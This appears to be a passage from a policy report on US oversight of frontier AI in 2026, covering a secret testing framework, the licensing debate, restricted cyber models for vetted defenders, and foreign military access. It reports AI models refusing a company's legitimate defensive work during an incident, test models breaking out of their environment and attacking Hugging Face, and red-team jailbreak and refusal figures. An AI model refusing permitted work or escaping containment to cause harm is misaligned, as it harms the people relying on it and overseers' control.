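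The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This does not quite contradict CNBC's sources, because a company might be free to stay out of Gold Eagle but still have to submit its list of partners once it joined. The executive order describes a similar arrangement, in which a developer that volunteers gets the government's help in choosing its partners.

The claim comes from two anonymous sources, who would be weak evidence alone, but the companies' own statements support part of it. Anthropic announced on 26 June that the administration had approved the limited return of Mythos 5, and OpenAI acknowledged the request to restrict Sol. The claim is therefore credible for restricted programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, and for Sol's 13 days in preview. The evidence does not show that officials choose the customers for ordinary models, which anyone with a credit card can use.

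Even this limited power worries critics because no published rules govern it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gave a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election, refuse its Democratic counterpart and keep both decisions secret. Nobody has reported such a case. But without published criteria, a rejected organisation would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly, or even to find out that they had considered it.

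Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, according to Nextgov/FCW, but he did not name the companies in the new testing programme. His statement suggests that the NSA did not yet have all the access it wanted. The agency already used Mythos and may well want new models both for testing and for its own operations.

### The unpublished framework

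Officials met their deadline, and on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Two days later, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies were proposing ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts.

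The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not find out, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has a copy, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There was no sign of a published version by early December.

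The programme excludes open-weight models, the White House told the major companies in August. This is a strange exception if the aim is to keep hacking tools away from criminals, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The reason may be practical, since the leading American developers mostly sell closed models and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

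A Tech Policy Press article proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer basic questions about it, starting with what makes a model covered, which so far they can't. The article also suggested that officials keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based for example on the computing power used in training, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review. Publishing a computing threshold would do the government little harm, since an attacker can learn almost nothing about how to misuse a model from the amount of computing power used to train it.

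In the autumn the administration added oversight without giving officials any clear new right to see models early. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. An auditor under the accord might see a model before the public does, but would do so as the company's evaluator, not as a government official.

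In October, CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), CISA and the NSA's AI security centre issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that one recommended step is to notify the government. If a developer did so, officials could learn of a dangerous model months before its release, but the notice would not give them access to the model.

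Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 8 November 2026). If that arrangement lasts, the people who test a model will work much more closely with the people who decide what to do about it than they did in May.

### Is it licensing?

Critics with quite different politics have called the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that the secret framework, the export controls and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to "de facto licensing". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank more sympathetic to the technology industry, had published a similar conclusion by 26 June in a post, *What Should Be Done* (2026). The post cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's prediction, made when Trump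 signed the order, that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary.

The Commerce Department's action on Fable 5 looks more like a product recall than the refusal of a licence. A company needs a licence before it acts, but Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and the government intervened three days later. If Anthropic had needed a licence, the dispute would have come before the release.

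"De facto licensing" fits GPT-5.6 much better and is a fair description of the 13 days its release was delayed. OpenAI had a launch planned, held it back at the government's request and released the model the day after officials reportedly gave it "the green light". The company could probably have legally refused. But it had just watched the government force its main competitor to take two products offline, and a 13-day delay was minor by comparison.

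The order's promise not to create licensing covers only what that section of the order authorises, and does not restrict the powers that the Commerce Department already had under other laws. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the promise. The administration could keep the promise and still stop a release, which makes the clause much less reassuring to developers than it sounds.

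There is far less evidence about the months since August. Under the order, a model that scores above the NSA's threshold becomes "covered", which Tillipman compares to a classified risk label. The order does not make this label grounds for blocking a release, and it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The framework might add such conditions, but nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

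Developers have kept releasing models. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and two new Google models among the recent releases as of mid-November. Whatever review exists has therefore not stopped the leading companies, but they may still have had to ask first, because a licensing office that approved every application would produce the same list. The public record does not yet establish that the United States now has a permanent system for licensing frontier models, though people who read the events of June and July that way may turn out to be right.

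Kristian Stout praised the White House's AI order for treating AI as a security issue without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model, in comments published by the International Center for Law & Economics as *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*. He also warned that classified tests and federal determinations could become gatekeeping that favours established companies. This is plausible, since OpenAI can afford staff with security clearances to deal with the NSA and a new company may not be able to.

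The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. That would be closer to real licensing than anything in the order, but companies would know the rules and could appeal.

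Tillipman expects the pressure to come mainly through government purchasing. An agency could require its suppliers to take part in the framework, or give higher scores to bids from companies that do. A contractor that builds a product on another company's model could then pass the requirement on to that company. She points to FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, which began as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to the government, and was eventually written into law. Agencies have good reason to do the same with AI, since few could test a model's hacking abilities themselves and none wants to be blamed for buying a model that causes a disaster.

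Her examples come from other programmes, so this is still a forecast. But the incentives she describes were already visible in June. Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Anthropic also welcomed the order, although it was in court against the same administration. NSPM-11 strengthens those incentives by directing the security agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. A developer with no direct or indirect federal business could ignore these incentives but would still be subject to export controls.

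## Which capabilities do only vetted users get?

Most of the capabilities that developers kept from the public in 2026 concern hacking. Recent models can find unknown flaws in software, called vulnerabilities, and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take it over. Developers gave vetted users access to these abilities. Most of these users are companies that defend software or infrastructure, and few work for a military.

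### The restricted releases

Anthropic set the pattern on 7 April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All but the Linux Foundation are companies, and Google sells a competing model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

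On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which are essentially the same model with different safeguards. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic had pitched Fable as a safer version of Mythos.

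*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two tiers that OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with looser filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can develop exploits and refuses fewer requests than the public version.

In September, OpenAI planned to sell GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers but to let only a small group of "alpha testers" use it for advanced security work at first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards would also interrupt some legitimate work at launch.

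Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. That release is harder to classify because a company may limit early access for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as a shortage of computing power.

| Model | What the developer withheld | Who got it | How users are approved | Did the public get it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The whole model | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Anthropic chose them and set security requirements | No, but Fable 5 followed after nine weeks |
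| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Security work that Fable 5 blocks | A small group, with wider access to Mythos 5.1 from October | Application and identity check, with US government review for the top tier | Only as Fable 5, released the same day |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 | A version trained for security work | Approved users of Daybreak Red | Identity check, legal statements and limits on use | No, but its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is public |
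| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Advanced security functions | Alpha testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow | OpenAI chose the testers and did not name them | The general model, but not those functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic has since opened its programme much further. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for testing systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids and flight software.

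All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, and individuals can apply for Defense Access. Applicants are still vetted, but access is no longer limited to an exclusive group. Six months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, a freelance researcher with a paid plan and a record of reporting vulnerabilities could apply to use a later version.

### What approval unlocks

Approved users often get the same model that anyone can buy, but with fewer requests blocked. Anthropic measured the difference with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges. With the public safeguards, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model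 completed 34, or 68%.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. So in this test, Red Team users got essentially all of the model's capability, while Defense users got only a little more than the public.

Removing filters is not always enough to give vetted users a capability. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual filters and 2.0% without them, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

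The extra training did less for the model's skill, so OpenAI is mainly giving vetted users a model that refuses fewer requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but worse at a task that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them. It sometimes wrote reports that were too short.

If the public model already has the skill, the restriction is fragile, because anyone who gets past the model's refusals and filters has much of what vetted users have. OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, and Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The filters might catch some of the remaining 8.5%. Mythos Preview did not have this weakness, because outsiders had no version of it to trick.

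### Who are the vetted users?

Security companies use the restricted models in products for their customers. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes Cloudflare using OpenAI's analysis to find the most urgent flaws and propose repairs, and CrowdStrike using the cyber models to assess risks in cloud systems. A business can therefore benefit from a restricted model without an account or knowing which model its supplier uses.

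Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises "a more cautious approach" to applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the risk that someone will pass on or repurpose the capability is higher. A weapons manufacturer may therefore find it harder to get approval than a hospital.

Some military and intelligence bodies have access, but the evidence varies in quality. The best-documented case is NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month in its work with OpenAI. In *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, Tucker (2026) also reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. The claim that NATO also received Mythos Preview is less certain. It comes from a Financial Times report that SiliconANGLE relayed in *Anthropic expands Project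 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the testers with full access to Astra included the US government, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The official statement doesn't identify an agency or describe how the government uses the model.

The reports by Axios and The New York Times about the NSA and Mythos are more specific but rely on anonymous sources. The two accounts agree, so the NSA very probably had the model, but how the agency uses it is much less certain. In April, Anthropic acknowledged only that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. The report of CISA's access in June also relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

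Even if all these reports are true, the Anthropic and OpenAI releases are not defense-only, because companies had access to every one of them. The public list of launch partners for Mythos Preview included no government agencies.

### How capable are the models?

Anthropic justified withholding Mythos Preview by pointing to thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

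The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, tried Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can run attacks safely. One range requires a 32-step attack. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges from start to finish.

A long attack is a demanding test because a failure at any step can end it. If a model had an independent 95% chance of completing each step, it would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. A single full success is impressive, but the success rate matters more to a defender, and Anthropic's summary does not give it. A real network may also be harder to attack than a simulated one if somebody is monitoring it.

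Companies also got strong results when they used the model on their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

The model was better at finding real flaws than at judging how serious they were. Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

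Most of OpenAI's evidence about Astra comes from its own tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the problems in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and found two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In a separate test, Astra built an attack on a protected browser that could run commands on a computer as soon as the user opened a file.

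Both companies profit from a reputation for powerful security models, and Forlini notes that OpenAI considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue. But a vulnerability is much harder to exaggerate than a benchmark score, because the software's maintainers have to confirm and repair it. The flaws that outside maintainers have patched are therefore the best evidence that the capability is real.

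### The argument for a head start

The same skill lets a defender find a flaw and an attacker exploit it, so an immediate public release would help both. Anthropic argues that defenders should get access first. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Until then, defenders could repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find. A temporary advantage can have lasting benefits because a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. Repairs to widely used software also protect people outside Glasswing, as long as they install the update.

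This example uses Anthropic's figures. Suppose Mythos Preview finds a serious flaw in an open-source program on the first day of a six-month (182-day) head start. Such a flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which leaves users 168 days to install the patch before attackers get an equal tool. Assuming that 80% of affected systems have the patch by then, only 20% are still exposed, so the head start has worked for this flaw.

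The head start helps much less when the example includes all the flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). If that share never rose, and 80% of systems installed each patch, the head start would remove 11% of the exposure (0.14 × 0.8). To remove half of it, maintainers would have to patch about 63% of the flaws.

The two-week average is probably too optimistic as well. It presumably counts only patched flaws, so it doesn't yet include the slowest repairs.

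The 14% was an early figure, and Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing a flaw. But later counts don't show a clear improvement. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities, or 6%. By October, Glasswing partners and Anthropic had found about 134,500 vulnerabilities, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that just over 9,300 patches had been released, or 7%.

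These counts cover different groups of flaws, so they don't show a trend. The October total comes from only 33 organisations, which classified their findings in different ways, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. OpenAI's repair programme for open-source software has a somewhat better ratio of repairs to findings. *Daybreak* lists 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers accepted, or 17% of the findings. None of these figures is evidence that repair is keeping up with discovery.

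The main constraint is the number of people available to fix vulnerabilities. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they were already flooded with worthless AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Companies that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. These flaws were probably easier on average, but the result suggests that many organisations could gain more from having more staff to fix flaws than from access to a restricted model.

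Faster patching can also disrupt systems. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the November failure of an internal NSA network to patches for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It also cites a report that Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems. Organisations must therefore use some of their head start to test each patch properly, or risk causing the kind of outage they were trying to prevent.

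Nobody knows how long the head start will last. Anthropic's forecast implies it would end between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, so at least one rival caught up sooner than forecast. But Astra has safeguards, and the head start lasts until attackers get an equally capable model without them.

The case for a head start is therefore good but limited. It is strongest for companies such as Mozilla, which can fix their own software quickly and send the update to millions of people. Volunteer projects may mostly end the same months with a longer list of known flaws that they haven't fixed. Money and staff would help those projects more than a longer restriction would.

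### Who loses from restricted access?

At first, most defenders did not have access through Glasswing. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand in need by that estimate.

Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders in an emergency. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, apparently because their safeguards misidentified the defense as an attack. The company used an open-source Chinese model instead.

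Developers have tried to reduce this problem. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic also aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, though an organisation that applies during an attack may not get access in time.

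Small organisations also benefit indirectly, because they mostly run software that larger ones maintain. A village clinic doesn't need Mythos if Microsoft uses it to fix security flaws in Windows and the clinic installs the update. The clinic gets much less protection if it depends on old software that nobody maintains.

Foreign organisations depend partly on the US government for access. Glasswing had members in many countries, and Anthropic wants more, but Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access. The operator of an allied country's power grid could therefore need American approval to test its own network with the fewest restrictions. Several allied governments have also asked for access themselves.

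Including intelligence agencies among the vetted users raises a different concern, because some of them attack as well as defend. If the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can report it so that everyone is safer, or keep it secret to spy on a foreign network. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in both American and foreign systems. There is no public account of what it did with the flaws it found.

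The NSA has American military networks to protect, and excluding it would not stop it from hacking. But the argument for giving vetted users a head start assumes that they will get security flaws repaired, so it justifies early access for an agency only if the agency reports most of the flaws it finds instead of keeping them secret.

NATO's use of Daybreak has some of the same ambiguity. OpenAI describes the programme as a way to help defenders, but NATO's November exercise, Crossed Swords, trained people to use AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that can include attacks. Practising attacks is a normal way to learn defense. The exercise doesn't show that NATO has used these models against anyone, but it does show how similar defensive and offensive uses are.

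Restricted access also favours organisations that are already well connected. Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, was also Anthropic's main cloud supplier. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, while newcomers face an in-depth review. A security company with early access can offer its customers better protection than a rival without it, and may keep those customers after the restriction ends.

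Any sensible list of early users would include companies such as Microsoft and Apple, because billions of people use their software. That answers part of this complaint, since it justifies letting them in first, but it does not justify giving them exclusive access for longer than the head start requires. Anthropic's decision to open Mythos 5.1 to a much wider group in October was a reasonable response.

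Anthropic published the names of its launch partners, but OpenAI declined to name Astra's alpha testers. That secrecy makes OpenAI's choice of users harder to defend, because outsiders cannot check its claim that the testers protect critical infrastructure.

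## How do other countries' militaries obtain frontier models?

A government outside the United States can buy from a developer in its own country, buy from an American company, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Some governments do several of these at once. For example, France's armed forces buy from a French company, while the country's national cyber agency takes part in OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

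### France and Mistral

Mistral AI, a Paris company, sells closed models and also publishes open-weight ones. It signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry on 16 December 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement runs for three years and that the ministry has not disclosed its value.

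The agreement lets the whole ministry use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers public bodies under the ministry's authority, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the work. The ministry set up AMIAD in 2024 to coordinate projects that the services had been running separately.

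Mistral promised to install its products on French infrastructure and fine-tune models on defense data, as Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. "Defense data" could range from maintenance manuals to intelligence reports. If it includes secrets, the fine-tuned models will be defense-only in the same sense that Claude Gov is.

The French defense ministry will probably use Mistral's models mostly for clerical work. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* lists transcription, translation, document analysis and improvements to the ministry's own models. In April 2026, Mistral (2026) also described joint research with AMIAD on robotics and embedded systems (software that runs inside equipment). This research could eventually bring Mistral's models much closer to weapons.

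The French defense ministry launched a chatbot platform for its staff, GenIAl, in December 2024, a year before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. GenIAl runs open-weight models on the ministry's internal network, and the ministry replaces them regularly. The platform passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. The ministry's own staff developed it, partly to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. According to LeMagIT, neither the ministry nor Mistral would say whether Mistral's closed models will be added to the platform.

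This independence leaves France with a weaker model. Mistral reports that graders who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4, the company's best model, on 78% of coding prompts. The ministry can use non-European software but generally limits it to less sensitive work inside its own data centres. Even the French option depends on American hardware, since Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips.

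A national supplier can also be hard to sell to neighboring countries. Arcadia, a French military command project involving Mistral and the arms companies Thales and Safran, failed to win European funding in 2026. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was "deemed too typically French". Mistral has had more success with Luxembourg's army, winning two contracts worth €44 million over five years. It also displays the logo of Singapore's defense ministry among its customers, but doesn't say what the ministry bought.

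### State access to Mistral Large 4

Before the full release of Large 4, Mistral gave some state authorities and leading cybersecurity companies a private connection to the model so that they could examine its hacking abilities. Mistral also opened a public preview on 6 October 2026, which it monitored and which automatically blocked malicious requests (Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*). The private partners got the same model with less moderation and extended cyber capabilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*.

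Mistral published the weights on 29 October, at most 23 days after the authorities got access. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* describes their access as testing. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that, according to Mistral, tests by governments and companies helped it improve the released version. None of these accounts names a military among the testers.

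Some exclusive access continued after the release. Mistral kept back a variant specialised in penetration testing, which means simulating attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Selected partners can use it under contract, subject to checks, according to KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs*. One partner is Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company. Because of the checks, these partners are vetted users in the same sense as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

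The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, is also trying Large 4, but accounts of its work differ. KultureGeek describes the agency using the model to find flaws and audit code. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports only that ENISA is testing open and closed models to understand their abilities. Both could be true, but the safer reading is that ENISA has access for testing.

### Britain and the American suppliers

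Britain relies much more on American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for an air-gapped cloud. Google had started offering its Gemini models on air-gapped clouds a few weeks earlier, so the ministry can probably run Gemini there, though the contract is not evidence that any British officer uses it.

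The rest of the British evidence has the same problem. The ministry announced a large partnership with Palantir that month, and Palantir had already brought Claude to American classified networks. But Palantir's software works with several developers' models, so the partnership is not evidence of which ones British forces use. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had bought a high-security cloud from Amazon for itself and the two other main intelligence agencies, but that purchase predates the current generation of models. Britain clearly has places to run American models on secret data, but these deals do not show which models, if any, run there.

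The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview are better documented. The institute is a civilian body and had access for testing, so its results are not evidence that GCHQ or the armed forces had the model for their own work.

Allied organisations have obtained some restricted American models. Several allied cyber agencies are in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and NATO reportedly received Mythos Preview. New applicants from allied countries must pass a joint review by Anthropic and the US government to get access to Anthropic's least restricted tier.

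The Commerce Department's June 2026 order treated the staff of America's closest allies like any other foreign nationals, which showed how little protection an alliance gives. The allies fared no worse than most American customers, who also lost access to the models, but a lasting version of the order could have cut off only foreigners.

Mistral has used this risk to promote its own models. Guillaume Lample, one of its founders, told Journal du Net that some customers could not use closed models to defend themselves because they had little or no access to them. The Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) argues that the June restrictions increased demand for European AI, which is plausible.

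### Chinese military use of public models

Most public evidence about the Chinese military's models comes from tenders, patents and research papers. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders issued that year by People's Liberation Army (PLA) bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model family from Alibaba. This suggests that the PLA prefers DeepSeek, but a tender does not prove that anyone delivered what the buyer wanted.

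In one of the more specific examples, a PLA hospital approved a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors, the South China Morning Post reported in March 2025. DeepSeek made its published R1 model of that size by further training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so the hospital was probably using a model derived from an American one.

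Chinese military researchers had also used Llama directly. In a 2024 paper, a group including members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a version of Llama fine-tuned on military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use. When Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not stop researchers who already had the weights.

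These examples are old for this field. Chinese companies have since published much stronger models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the PLA can download like anyone else. The examples show that the Chinese military has adapted public models, but not whether Chinese developers also give it better ones in private. A secret arrangement would be unlikely to appear in an open tender.

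### American military use of open weights

The United States also adapts public models for military use, alongside its closed models. In November 2024, days after the report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The contractor Scale AI then introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 further trained on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. Scale AI offered it only inside controlled government systems, so it was a defense-only model.

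Customising the model did not guarantee good advice. Scale AI's advertising included an answer about which bombs to use against a building, and weapons experts called it worthless when The Intercept showed it to them. One advertisement is weak evidence about the whole product, but the company chose this example to publish.

Meta extended its permission to several European and Asian allies, and to NATO and EU institutions, in September 2025. The allies could already download Llama, so Meta was giving them legal permission to use it, whereas an American company that admits an ally to a restricted programme is giving it access to the model.

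In 2026 the Pentagon added two suppliers associated with open-weight models, Nvidia and Reflection AI. They were among the eight companies that had agreed terms for its classified networks by May. Nvidia, best known for chips, also publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, and Reflection is a start-up founded to build American open-weight models. Such models have an obvious attraction after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because if it has the weights and a permissive licence, it can alter a model or keep using it without the developer's help.

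The freedom to adapt a model can make even a foreign one attractive. Booz Allen, a large American defense contractor, tested Mistral Large 4 on finding flaws in source code and, in a statement that Mistral published, praised the freedom to tailor it to "our mission needs". The statement does not show that Booz Allen has supplied the model to the Pentagon.

### What open weights change

The table compares an open-weight model, a closed model in the developer's cloud, and a closed model on an isolated network. It describes the usual arrangement for each, which a contract can change.

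| | Closed, developer's cloud | Closed, isolated network | Open-weight, military's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to the base model | Usually, as a service | Usually, as a service | Anyone can download it |
| Who can retrain it | The developer | The developer, or the customer with its permission | The military or its contractors |
| What the developer sees of its use | Whatever the contract allows | Only what the customer shares | Only what the customer shares |
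| How the developer can cut off the military | Close the account | Withhold updates | Withhold later models |

A military that uses an open-weight model has no lead over the public or its adversaries in the base model. Any advantage has to come from its private data, further training, or the software and sensors it connects to the model. These additions can matter a great deal, but a rival with the same weights can make its own.

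The developer also loses its main safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but the filters on Mistral's own service do not come with the downloaded weights, so a military can run the model without any. It can also try to train away the model's built-in refusals, though training it on military documents is not enough. EdgeRunner AI's military version of an open-weight OpenAI model refused almost as often as the original.

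For some defensive work, a model that refuses less may be more useful than a more skilled one. According to Mistral's figures, reported by Computertrends, Mistral's Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 security exercises in the Cybench test, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they declined to attempt them. The comparison overstates Large 4's advantage for approved users of the American models, who get versions that block much less, but it is fairer for a foreign agency that has not obtained approval.

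A developer may not know that a military is using its open model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks, but it knew who the customer was and could negotiate terms. Meta had no such relationship with the makers of ChatBIT. Licences still matter to organisations that obey them. Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows further training and commercial use, but anyone offering the model as a service to others needs a separate licence. A ministry could run its own copy, while a contractor hosting it for several agencies might have to pay.

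Outsiders can at least examine the base model. FitzGerald and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 military questions without needing permission from DeepSeek or the PLA, and it answered about two-thirds of them. Their result is a starting point for judging what a Chinese officer might get from the same model, but the PLA may have trained its copy to answer more. The public would not see those changes, and the developer would not learn from them how to improve its next release.

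### Is early or exclusive access peculiar to the United States?

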